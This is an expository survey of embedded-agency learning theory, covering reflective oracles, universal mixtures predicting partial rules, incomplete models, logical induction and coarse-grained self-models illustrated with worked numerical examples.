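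Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a hypothesis is instead a "universe", which specifies both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent therefore predicts its next action the same way it predicts its next observation. Its own action can also be evidence about the rest of the world, for example about another agent that runs similar code.

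The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a possible twin. Say that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives a weight of 0.8 to a universe in which the other player runs the same program and always makes the same move. It gives 0.2 to a universe in which the other player tosses a fair coin. Suppose both universes make the agent itself equally likely to cooperate, so that its choice doesn't change their weights. The expected payoffs are then

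cooperate: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent cooperates. It would defect if the weight of the first universe were below 3/7. An agent that treats the other player's move as fixed, whatever it does itself, always defects, since defecting pays more against either move.

The paper argues that an agent with a universal prior will tend to expect such similarities. Describing a universe with two copies of a 10,000-bit program requires specifying the program only once, so the description is nearly 10,000 bits shorter than if the universe contained two unrelated programs of that length. This is a reason to take similarity seriously before seeing any evidence, but seeing the other player behave differently would quickly outweigh it.

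The agents in the paper also need a grain of truth, which the paper obtains by using reflective oracles, for a class that includes every computable universe. The paper proves that its agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. Fallenstein and colleagues derived a different kind of equilibrium, in which players choose actions by what the actions cause, so even two identical players would defect. Philosophers still disagree about which way of choosing is rational, and reflective oracles are compatible with both.

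### Recovering the hypotheses from the forecasts

A reflective oracle computes its best predictor's forecasts, so a machine can use those forecasts to define new hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis could be that the next symbol is 1 with half the probability that the predictor gives it. Kusum shows that every hypothesis computable from the forecasts of a predictor in the class is also in the class. She then asks whether the reverse can hold, with every hypothesis in the class computable from the forecasts alone.

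Dominance doesn't guarantee this. Kusum proves that for any predictor that gives every string nonzero probability, there is another hypothesis whose probabilities are always within a factor of two of the predictor's but that can't be computed from the predictor. The small differences in probability can encode a sequence that isn't computable from the predictor. But the proof doesn't show that this hypothesis is in the reflective class, and Kusum leaves open whether the standard predictor already has the property.

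Her theorem is that we can choose a dominant predictor that does. She starts with the standard one and changes its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. There is one such history for every pair of a hypothesis and a string. If the hypothesis gives 1 a probability of q after that string, she changes the forecast to

1/3 + q/3.

Suppose a hypothesis gives 1 a probability of 0.6 after the string 0110, and this pair is number 40 on the list. The new predictor's forecast after thirty-nine 1s and a 0 is then 0.533. We multiply this forecast by three and subtract one to recover the original probability.

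No sequence can begin with more than one of these histories, so the change affects at most one forecast in any sequence. The new forecast is always between 1/3 and 2/3, so the probability of a string falls by at most a factor of three. The new predictor therefore needs at most 1.6 bits more than the old one to encode data of any length, and it still dominates the class.

The learner's forecasts can thus contain a complete description of every hypothesis it considers, including itself. However, most of this information is in forecasts for histories that will never occur, so someone who only watches the learner predict real data can't read it. Kusum also put the information there deliberately, so the theorem gives us no reason to expect it in the forecasts of a predictor that wasn't built this way.

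### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes to within a third, a machine could run that program on a query about itself and then do the opposite of the likelier answer with certainty. The approximation by Leike and colleagues converges, but we can't know how close it is. Suppose a machine runs some program B and outputs 1 if B halts. If B halts after a trillion steps, a reflective oracle has to answer yes at a threshold of ½. The approximation may answer no until about the trillionth stage, and may then have to revise every other answer that depended on this one.

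If B never halts, the oracle may answer yes or no, so we can't conclude from a yes that B halts. More generally, Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine for deciding which programs halt works with every reflective oracle.

There are also many reflective oracles, and the definition provides no way to choose between them. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 otherwise. The oracle can answer yes always, never or with probability ½ without contradiction.

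The same freedom exists in games. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium of a game like this comes from some reflective oracle. If one driver uses an oracle that selects "both left" and the other uses one that selects "both right", each is wrongly certain that the other will make the same choice. If they met repeatedly, they could learn from the mistake, since each driver's hypothesis class includes the hypothesis that the other always keeps to a particular side. But the convergence theorems assume that all players share one oracle from the start.

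Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. In that case, they expect the convergence results to hold even if the real environment uses no oracle, as long as that environment is in the class.

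The hypotheses in the class also depend on the oracle. When a machine never halts, the oracle may complete its output in any way, and Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability measure, some reflective oracle makes that measure computable. A learner might predict the digits of Ω perfectly with one oracle, but with another it needs about one bit for each digit. The class includes the ordinary computable hypotheses whichever oracle is used. Some reflective oracles are so complicated that no program can approximate them even in the limit.

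A real learner could stop the approximation at some stage, but it would then be an ordinary computable learner, and Putnam's argument would apply to it.

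## Learning some regularities when no hypothesis is true

A computable learner can't have a true hypothesis about every process that reacts to its forecasts, and in a large world it will often lack one for other reasons too. The relative loss bound still keeps its code length close to that of its best hypothesis. But a short code doesn't guarantee that the learner's conclusions will converge or that its latent variables will correspond to anything real, and we usually want both. Even so, a learner without a true hypothesis can often learn part of how the world works, including the effects of its own actions.

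### Confidence in false hypotheses

Suppose a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.6, and gives each a weight of ½. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. After 10,000 tosses the difference is typically around 100, and 100 extra heads give odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. The learner is then practically certain of a false hypothesis. But the difference keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the learner will later be just as certain of the other hypothesis, and its posterior never converges.

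The learner's forecasts are also poorly calibrated, meaning that events it forecasts at 60% don't happen 60% of the time. Most of its forecasts are close to 40% or 60%, and heads comes up half the time after either. Adding a fair coin to the hypotheses would solve both problems, but in general nobody knows which hypothesis is missing.

The two coins are equally wrong, so the learner has no reason to prefer one in the long run. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested whether a Bayesian learner settles on its best hypothesis when one is clearly better than the rest. They used linear regression, which models a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise.

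In their control data, each point had 50 inputs, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. For the other data set, they tossed a fair coin for each point. After heads, they set all the inputs and the output to zero. After tails, they generated the point as before but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance was still 1/40. The learner chose between models that used none of the inputs, the first one, the first two and so on. In all of these models, the noise had the same variance everywhere, which is false for the second data set. But the model with the first four inputs could still represent the right weights, and no other model could predict the output better.

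Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. The Bayesian learner did very well on the control data. On the other data it favoured models with too many inputs, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only after a very large number of data points, and it needed even more when they repeated the experiment with 100 inputs. They suspect that with an unlimited number of inputs it would never recover. They didn't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that a similar failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem.

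The learner went wrong because the complicated models gave it a shorter code. At the zero points, models with many inputs all predict nearly the same output, while elsewhere they disagree. A mixture of them is therefore confident at the zero points and unsure elsewhere, which suits data with two noise levels better than any single model does. The mixture can give a shorter code than the best model even when the weights inside its models are wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone who cares only about code length. Problems arise when we use the same posterior to predict averages or infer latent variables. Since the argument doesn't depend on what the latent variables stand for, a learner's self-model could go wrong in the same way.

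Grünwald and van Ommen make the learner update more slowly by raising the probability that each hypothesis gives the data to a power between 0 and 1. Ten black marbles, for example, favoured one kind of bag by 83 to 1, but with a power of 0.4 they would favour it by only about 6 to 1. They choose the power by checking how well the resulting posteriors predict later data. Their method did almost as well as standard Bayesian inference on the control data and far better on the other data. They chose this example to expose the problem, and they say it is still unknown how often real data cause it.

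### Predicting every second bit

Instead of asking for a good model of everything, we can ask whether a learner will find a simple regularity in data that are otherwise a mess. Take the sequence

00 11 11 00 11 00 …

in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. The odd bits can be anything. They might follow a rule that no program can calculate, or something might choose them after reading the learner's forecasts. The universal mixture may then contain no true hypothesis about the sequence, but a child would soon predict the even bits.

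The relative loss bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture will do the same. One hypothesis treats the odd bits as coin tosses and predicts that each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. It needs one bit per pair, and the mixture needs at most a constant number of extra bits in total. But suppose the mixture exploits some pattern in the odd bits to encode them in 0.9 bits each. It could then use 0.1 bits on every even bit, by giving the right bit a probability of 0.93 forever, without violating the bound.

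Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) settled the question, which had been open for six years, in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They prove that the mixture always learns the even bits if we normalise its forecasts to add up to one, as Solomonoff did, but can fail to learn them if we use its raw forecasts, which leave some probability for the sequence to end. The choice between raw and normalised forecasts rarely matters elsewhere in the theory.

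For the failure, they first build a string after which the mixture expects almost nothing to follow:

1. Choose a number n and start with an empty string.
2. Run a program that approximates the mixture from below.
3. Whenever the estimate for one of the two possible next bits rises above 2^(−n), add the other bit to the string.

Each added bit discards more than 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Each of its two continuations then has a probability of at most 2^(−n). The string is much more probable, because a program can build it from n alone. If n is 100, specifying it takes about 14 bits, so the string has a probability of at least 2^(−14), up to a constant factor, while its two continuations together have at most 2^(−99). The mixture therefore assigns a probability of at most about 2^(−85), again up to a constant factor, to another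 bit following.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many strings of this kind and then write every bit twice. If a program stops after some bit of the original sequence, a slightly longer program prints the doubled sequence and stops between the two copies of that bit. Such programs have at least a fixed share of the mixture's weight infinitely often, so the forecast for the repeated bit keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount.

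The missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit. For example, a forecast might give the right bit 0.7, the wrong bit 0.001 and the end of the sequence 0.299. Dividing by 0.701, the total for the two bits, raises the right bit's probability to 0.9986. With this correction, the probability of the right bit at even positions converges to 1 whatever the odd bits are. The theorem covers every computable rule that predicts some of the bits and never makes a mistake.

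The proof compares programs that break the rule with programs that follow it. If a program breaks the rule, we can find where the first violation occurs from its output, so the program is also a complete description of the string that ends there. The programs that describe the same string in this way have a combined weight of at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of that string. Programs that follow the rule don't have to specify where a string ends, and along any infinite sequence the ratio of their weight to that of the rule-breaking programs becomes arbitrarily large.

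The rule must signal when it is making no prediction. Suppose bit n is 1 if program number n halts and 0 otherwise. A rule could run program n and predict a 1 if it halts. This rule would never be wrong, but at each 0 it would run forever without signalling that it had no prediction. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind.

### How fast the mixture learns a partial rule

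The last step of the proof relied on a result that Lattimore and colleagues knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, couldn't find a public version of it. They give a different proof that the normalised forecasts converge, and theirs also limits the errors along the way. (They also think that the failure without normalisation affects only some versions of the universal mixture.)

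The error of a forecast is the probability it gives to the wrong bit. If a k-bit program prints the whole sequence, the errors of the mixture's forecasts add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some partial rules the total error can instead grow without limit, although very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, so the errors still shrink to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov's upper bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule.

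Bauwens and Kuznetsov get a much better bound for classification, where a learner receives an input, predicts its label and then sees the right answer. Learning to tell colour films from black-and-white ones should be easy, for example, but a hypothesis that gave probabilities to the films themselves would be enormously complicated. If the rule for the labels runs within a fixed time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only slightly faster than k³ for a k-bit rule. Ignoring unknown constants, the bound for a 20-bit rule is about 3 million, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ for partial rules in general. The actual errors could be lower, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound for partial rules could be improved.

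A learner's total classification error can grow without limit, even when the correct label is always 0. If the learner takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels, its total error stays below a constant.

### An agent's own actions as the arbitrary bits

AIXI normally treats its actions as given in this way and predicts only its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's version, joint AIXI, predicts actions and observations as one history. Its actions correspond to the odd bits.

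Because joint AIXI predicts its own actions, it also treats them as evidence about its hypotheses. Suppose it gives two hypotheses equal weight, then takes an action to which the first assigned a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1 before the agent has observed anything. In ordinary AIXI, taking an action doesn't change the weights.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the unnormalised joint mixture assigns the resulting rewards a probability that falls to zero as the sequence grows. The ordinary AIXI mixture includes a hypothesis that describes this environment exactly, so by dominance its probability for the same rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. The joint mixture therefore doesn't dominate the ordinary one. Wyeth and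 Hutter conjecture that the ordinary mixture doesn't dominate the joint one either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

Normalisation helps here too. The normalised joint mixture learns to predict any deterministic, computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. This is encouraging for embedded learners, because an agent can learn the consequences of its actions without a true hypothesis about how it chooses them.

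The failure Wyeth and Hutter describe depends on an adversary who picks the actions, and joint AIXI itself may never choose such actions. In the test environment, an agent that had learned how rewards work would choose 1 every time, and a constant sequence is easy to predict. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, although they think this is unlikely.

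### Incomplete models

The rule "every even bit repeats the one before" gives no probabilities for the odd bits, so it is not a hypothesis in the sense used so far. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) treats such a rule as the set of every probability distribution over sequences that obeys it. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. Such a set is called an incomplete model.

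Incomplete models can also restrict an observation without determining it. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model might require only that the next one is odd. Another might require that each of three symbols always has a probability of at least 0.1. That model would fit any process seen through a sensor that outputs a random symbol 30% of the time.

A sequence can satisfy many incomplete models at once, for instance if the even bits repeat and every tenth pair is 11. Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. (The list can be infinite, and each model has to meet a technical condition about how to update it on data.)

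The method is a betting market in which the forecaster's probabilities serve as prices and each incomplete model has gamblers who bet on it. A gambler for the repeated bits buys a share that pays 1 if the next even bit is a repeat. If the forecast for a repeat is 0.8, the share costs 0.8 and the gambler gains 0.2. If the forecast kept returning to 0.8, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit. An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the gamblers together make no profit. Each gambler can then win only what the others lose, and since their budgets are limited, so are each gambler's winnings. The forecasts for a repeat must therefore approach 1.

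The data-generating process may depend on the forecasts as long as it obeys the rule. Suppose the threshold device chooses each odd bit by reading the forecast for it, then repeats it as the next even bit. The forecaster loses at least one bit on each odd bit, as before, but it still learns the repetition, so its loss on the even bits shrinks towards zero.

Kosoy doesn't consider how much computation the forecaster needs, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon the forecasts get close to the rule. The convergence is also weaker than that of a Bayesian learner with a true hypothesis. Once such a learner has converged, even its forecasts for the distant future are reliable, while Kosoy's forecaster is reliable only over a period we have to choose in advance.

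### A limit on the number of bad forecasts

Kusum shows that the reflective predictor, which is among its own hypotheses, can learn incomplete models without a special market. Her result, which also bounds the number of mistakes, applies to models that give computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of a 1 after each history. For the repeated bits, the bounds are 0 and 1 at odd positions, which rules out nothing, and both equal the previous bit at even positions.

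Suppose a model requires the chance of rain after a dry day to be between 0.2 and 0.4, and the predictor forecasts 0.5. Let d be the distance to the nearest permitted value, which here is 0.1. We can correct the forecast by moving it to 0.4, and do the same whenever a forecast is outside the limits. The corrected forecasts are a new hypothesis. Because a program can calculate them from the predictor's own forecasts and the limits, this hypothesis is in the reflective class, and dominance limits how many bits it can save compared with the predictor. If the true process obeys the limits, each correction saves at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average. It follows that

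2 × (expected sum of all the d²) ≤ (K of the limits + a constant) × ln 2.

If the limits and the constant together take 100 bits, the right-hand side is 69.3. Each forecast off by more than 0.1 adds more than 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the left-hand side. The expected number of such forecasts is therefore at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,466, however long the sequence is.

Dominance alone gives a stricter limit for a rule that fixes the bit exactly. Each time the original forecast gives the correct bit a probability below 0.9, the corrected forecast of 1 saves at least 0.152 bits. The total saving is at most 100 bits, so this can happen at most 657 times.

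| Forecasts off by more than | Expected number, any computable limits | Number, rules that fix the bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 347,000 at most | about 6,900 at most |
| 0.1 | about 3,466 at most | about 657 at most |
| 0.5 | about 139 at most | about 100 at most |

For rules that fix the bit, the reflective predictor's errors also total at most 69.3 over the infinite future. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found that the normalised universal mixture has no such limit. The argument about corrected forecasts doesn't work for the mixture because no program can calculate its forecasts, so the corrected version need not be in Solomonoff's class.

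Kusum's result also covers rules that involve chance, such as a label that is 1 with probability 0.7 after certain inputs. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised universal mixture learns such rules. Kusum answers the question only for the reflective predictor.

Calibration follows from a similar argument. Suppose the predictor repeatedly gave heads a probability of about 0.6, but heads came up only half the time. A hypothesis that copied the predictor's other forecasts but replaced these with 0.5 would save an average of about 0.029 bits each time. If describing this hypothesis takes 100 bits, the predictor could make this error only about 3,400 times before violating dominance. Kusum proves that, on every sequence, the average outcome approaches the average forecast within any range of forecasts that keeps occurring. Her averages give gradually less weight to forecasts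 near the ends of the range, because a sharp cut-off at 0.5 could separate forecasts of 0.499 from forecasts of 0.500, and the threshold device responds differently to those two.

### Beliefs as prices

The reflective predictor has good guarantees, but no program can compute it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computable learner that can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. They developed the market method that Kosoy later adapted.

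Their learner is uncertain about the consequences of what it knows. Anyone with enough time can work out the 87,653rd digit of π, but until they do, it is reasonable for them to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who may know the laws of physics but can't work out all their consequences, needs a theory of this kind of uncertainty.

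In logical induction, the learner gives each sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1 dollar on each day. The price is its probability for the sentence. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of proof adds to a list of theorems. Traders see the prices and decide how many shares to buy or sell, using strategies that a program can produce quickly. ("Quickly" means that the time it takes on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³ steps.)

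Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has risked at most 15 dollars, and it then makes 50 cents a day with no risk. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if the proofs so far haven't ruled them out. A learner is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast strategy exploits it.

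A trader can specialise in a single regularity, like a gambler for an incomplete model, and doesn't need a complete model of anything. One trader might bet only that the outputs of a certain long computation are even. If the learner kept giving a substantial probability to odd outputs, this trader would exploit it. The learner therefore comes to give a high probability to even outputs, often long before it could run the computation.

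The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct includes more traders as the days pass. Each day it searches for prices at which the included traders, whose budgets are limited, together gain almost nothing.

### A sentence about its own price

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so the inductor's language can express statements about them. If the price of the twin prime conjecture is 85 cents today, the sentence "today's price of the twin prime conjecture is above 70 cents" is true. If the prices of such true sentences stayed well below a dollar day after day, a trader could profit by buying them. The learner thus develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

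A market can also trade a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. At a price of 30 cents, the sentence is true and every buyer makes 70 cents, while at 80 cents it is false and every seller makes 80 cents. This is the threshold device with a price in place of the forecast. A trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would leave the market without a stable price.

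Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. For instance, a trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and scale its order smoothly in between, making no trade at exactly 50 cents. A stable price therefore exists. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision.

We can write a sentence like this for each day. If the day's sentence were priced below 49 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the proof that it pays, and then buy another. It would make at least 51 cents each time and never have more than one share at risk. The same reasoning applies to prices above 51 cents, or any other fixed distance from 50, so the prices must approach 50 cents. The learner never finds out in time which of these sentences are true, since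 that depends on tiny differences in price. A logical inductor is a computable learner, so Putnam's argument applies to it. It still satisfies the logical induction criterion because the criterion excludes traders who could exploit those tiny differences.

### Trust in later beliefs

The learner's current prices also have to fit its beliefs about its future prices. Suppose its price for each new conjecture is 60 cents, but it expects an average price of 80 cents a year later. A trader can profit by buying the conjectures early if the prices do rise, or by betting against the expected rise if they don't. A logical inductor can't keep making either mistake, so in the long run its current price is close to the price it expects to have later.

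It also learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, if it assumes that a sentence's later price will be above 90 cents, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe this in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* as strong trust in its own reasoning process. This trust is weaker than the knowledge that one's own beliefs are true, which Alexander's machine with its own code could not have. The learner only expects its later beliefs to be right about as often as the later prices imply.

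All of this holds only in the long run, with no useful guarantee about how long that takes. A trader can make only a finite amount of money in a finite number of days, so the criterion allows absurd prices on any finite number of days. If we set a logical inductor's price for "1 + 1 = 2" to zero for the first trillion days, it would still be a logical inductor. Kusum's bound, by contrast, limits the number of bad forecasts from the first day on.

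Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. They say that its convergence bounds are poor and that it uses resources inefficiently. It also makes no decisions, not even about which questions to spend more time on. The algorithm shows that a program can have coherent beliefs about its own beliefs in the limit, but an embedded learner on an actual machine may never run long enough to benefit.

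## Whether a coarse model of oneself escapes the limits

An embedded learner might not need the detailed beliefs about itself that a logical inductor eventually acquires. A delivery robot can plan its day with a model that includes its six-hour battery life and its slowness on stairs but not the contents of its memory chips. Such a model comes from coarse-graining, which groups detailed states together and models only the groups. The robot can store this model, but whether the model also avoids the problems of self-reference depends on how the groups behave and on what reads the robot's forecasts.

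### Which level refers to itself

adamShimi (2020), in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, asked what a learner could throw out of a perfect world model to get a simpler one that is useful and doesn't refer to itself. In the comments, John Wentworth replied that it is the other way around. The low-level world is one large network of causes and effects. A robot's memory chips are matter like any other, and nothing at that level refers to itself. Self-reference appears when the robot compresses the network into a model small enough to hold. The compact model has a part that stands for the robot, and the robot has a world model, so the model also has to stand for itself.

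Wentworth therefore doesn't claim that abstraction removes self-reference, but he thinks the self-reference is manageable. The model can refer to itself the way a program that prints its own text does, and the learner can expand the inner copy only as far as a question requires, which programmers call lazy evaluation. He leaves open which questions such a model could answer, and how quickly.

adamShimi then suggested that the learner could treat itself as a black box. Wentworth answered that it would still need to know how its outputs affect its inputs, or it couldn't predict anything that its actions influence. He also wants the learner to be able to open the box. People who see a scan of their own brain should be able to learn from it, even if their usual self-model has no place for neurons.

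### What a small model saves

The main argument for coarse models is about size. Wentworth's 2019 post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* uses the example of a street map of New York, which has no room for the position of every atom in the streets. The map leaves out nearly everything, including potholes and water mains, but people can still use it to work out distances.

The following example is not from the post. Suppose a learner has eight bits of memory, three for a record about itself and five for everything else. The record has only eight possible values, so it can't describe the complete state of the other five bits, which have 32 possible states. But it can always hold the correct number of 1s among those five bits, because that number is between 0 and 5. The counting argument against complete self-description doesn't apply to a summary with few enough values, so coarse-graining removes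 the limit that comes from size.

Size isn't always an obstacle to an exact model either. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on adamShimi's post, pointed out that a program inside a world can be longer than an exact program for that world. Suppose the learner's code takes ten million bits, but a one-million-bit program behaves identically. A description of the world using the shorter program might take two million bits in total, which the learner could easily store. It might even have this exact model without recognising itself in it. Running the model fast enough would still be a problem, and a coarse model helps with that too.

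A summary can't answer every question. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) defines how good an abstraction is relative to a chosen set of questions. To answer them from the summary alone, we assume the most uncertain probability distribution compatible with it. Millidge calls the average difference between these answers and the true ones the abstraction's leakiness.

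Suppose a chess program has four opening moves, which it plays with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its self-model records only that it plays one of the first two in three quarters of its games. From this, we have to assume probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Using these instead of the true probabilities adds no bits to the average code length for which pair the next opening comes from, but it adds 0.06 bits per game for the exact move.

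### Coarser models and shallower models

Levels of abstraction are different from levels of nesting, which occur in thoughts like "I think that you think that I will turn left". Level-k reasoning, a theory of how people play games, describes levels of nesting. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the other players, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

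Suppose many people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players say 33 and level-2 players say 22. In a group of only level-2 players, each wrongly expects the others to average 33, but they average 22, so the winning number would have been about 15.

Interactive POMDPs, a framework for planning around other agents, have the same structure in their finite form. An agent at level k has beliefs about the world and about the other agents' beliefs, but it models those agents at level k − 1 or below. No finite nesting can avoid this. A model's depth is one more than the depth of the deepest model inside it, so a model of depth three can't contain another of depth three. A learner that predicts its own later decisions in this way has to treat its later self as a shallower thinker than it is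 now. (A model that refers to itself, as Wentworth proposes, has no finite depth, so the rule doesn't apply to it.)

Coarse-graining doesn't have this drawback. We can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner even if we can't predict the grandmaster's moves. Similarly, a robot's self-model can represent the robot as changing its plan about once an hour. This description can be true of the whole robot, including the part that does the self-modelling.

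If the robot acts on the summary, for instance by deciding to change its plans less often, the summary affects the behaviour it describes. *An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) gives a theory of layered probabilistic models in which each layer's probabilities follow from those in the layer below. The paper considers only stacks without cycles and leaves feedback loops for future work, so the theory doesn't yet cover a self-model that influences the learner.

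### When groups of states have dynamics of their own

Some groupings discard details needed for prediction, while others discard only irrelevant ones. *Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (Belle, 2018) gives the example of a university database in which courses are easy, medium or hard. A student with a low IQ gets a grade from 7 to 10 in an easy course and from 5 to 8 in any other course, with every grade in the range equally likely. Because medium and hard courses lead to the same grades, we can merge them into "not easy". We can also merge the grades in pairs into "bad", "ok" and "good". The student then gets "ok" or "good" with equal probability in an easy course, and "bad" or "ok" with equal probability in any other course.

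Belle's second database gives a weight of 0.9 to the rule that computer science courses are hard and 0.8 to the rule that physics courses are easy. If we merge both subjects into "science", there is no obvious weight for a rule about how hard science courses are, because the right weight depends on the mix of courses, which the merged category doesn't record.

The same condition applies to processes that unfold over time, such as Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A Markov chain is lumpable for a given grouping of its states if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving to each group. The groups then form a smaller Markov chain, so we can predict the next group from the present group alone.

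Take two imaginary robots with four states each. We want to keep track only of whether a robot is working (planning or driving) or resting (charging or waiting). The robots differ only in what they do after driving:

| Present state | Next: planning | Next: driving | Next: charging | Next: waiting | Total for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Driving, first robot | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
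| Driving, second robot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Charging | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Waiting | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first robot's chain is lumpable. If the robot is working, it will be working at the next step with probability 0.7, whichever of its two tasks it is doing. If it is resting, the probability is 0.4. Its self-model needs only these two numbers to predict when it will work, and more detail about the present state wouldn't improve those predictions.

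The second robot's chain isn't lumpable. After a rest this robot always starts by planning, so after one step of work it continues working with probability 0.7. After two steps it is probably driving, and the probability that it continues working falls to 0.34, then rises to 0.39 after three. A model that records only "working" has to use the long-run average, 0.52, which is wrong at each of these steps.

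The second robot could count how long it has been working, or it could split "working" into planning and driving. The chain is then lumpable again with planning, driving and resting as the groups, because the two resting states, charging and waiting, lead to each group with the same probabilities. A good self-model may therefore need more detail about some states than others.

### Predictable summaries of unpredictable systems

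In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a system with unpredictable details can have a predictable summary. They studied cellular automata, which are arrays of cells that change by a fixed local rule, like the Game of Life. Most of their tests used the 256 "elementary" rules, where the cells form a row, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

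Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a single coarse state. We could run the original rule for N steps and then summarise the result, or summarise first and run a coarse rule for one step. A grouping succeeds only if both methods give the same result for every starting pattern. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of labelling the block patterns black or white, except giving them all the same label. Blocks of four have 65,534 such labellings. They also searched for summaries with more than two states that lose as little information as possible.

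They found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. They suspect that the other 16 need more computing power than they had, but they don't know.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three cells were black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Nine cells make three blocks, so a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

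The coarse rule is easy to predict because every black region loses one block at each end per coarse step, so a region of ten blocks disappears after five coarse steps. Changing one white block's pattern can alter the cells over an ever wider area without affecting the summary. The black regions soon disappear, leaving the summary white everywhere, while the cells underneath may still be changing in complicated ways.

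Rule 184, a simple model of cars on a single lane, has a more useful summary. Each block of two road segments is empty, half full or full, and a coarse model with these three states shows where traffic is jammed, where it moves freely and where the road is empty.

Automata that can run any program are a harder test, because no program can answer every question about what they eventually do. Rule 110 is one of them, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found only two kinds of summary for it. One keeps most of the detail, with 63 states for the 64 possible patterns in blocks of six cells, and eliminates 28% of the patterns in blocks of twelve. The other only marks a pattern that the rule never produces, so it is blank from the first coarse step onwards.

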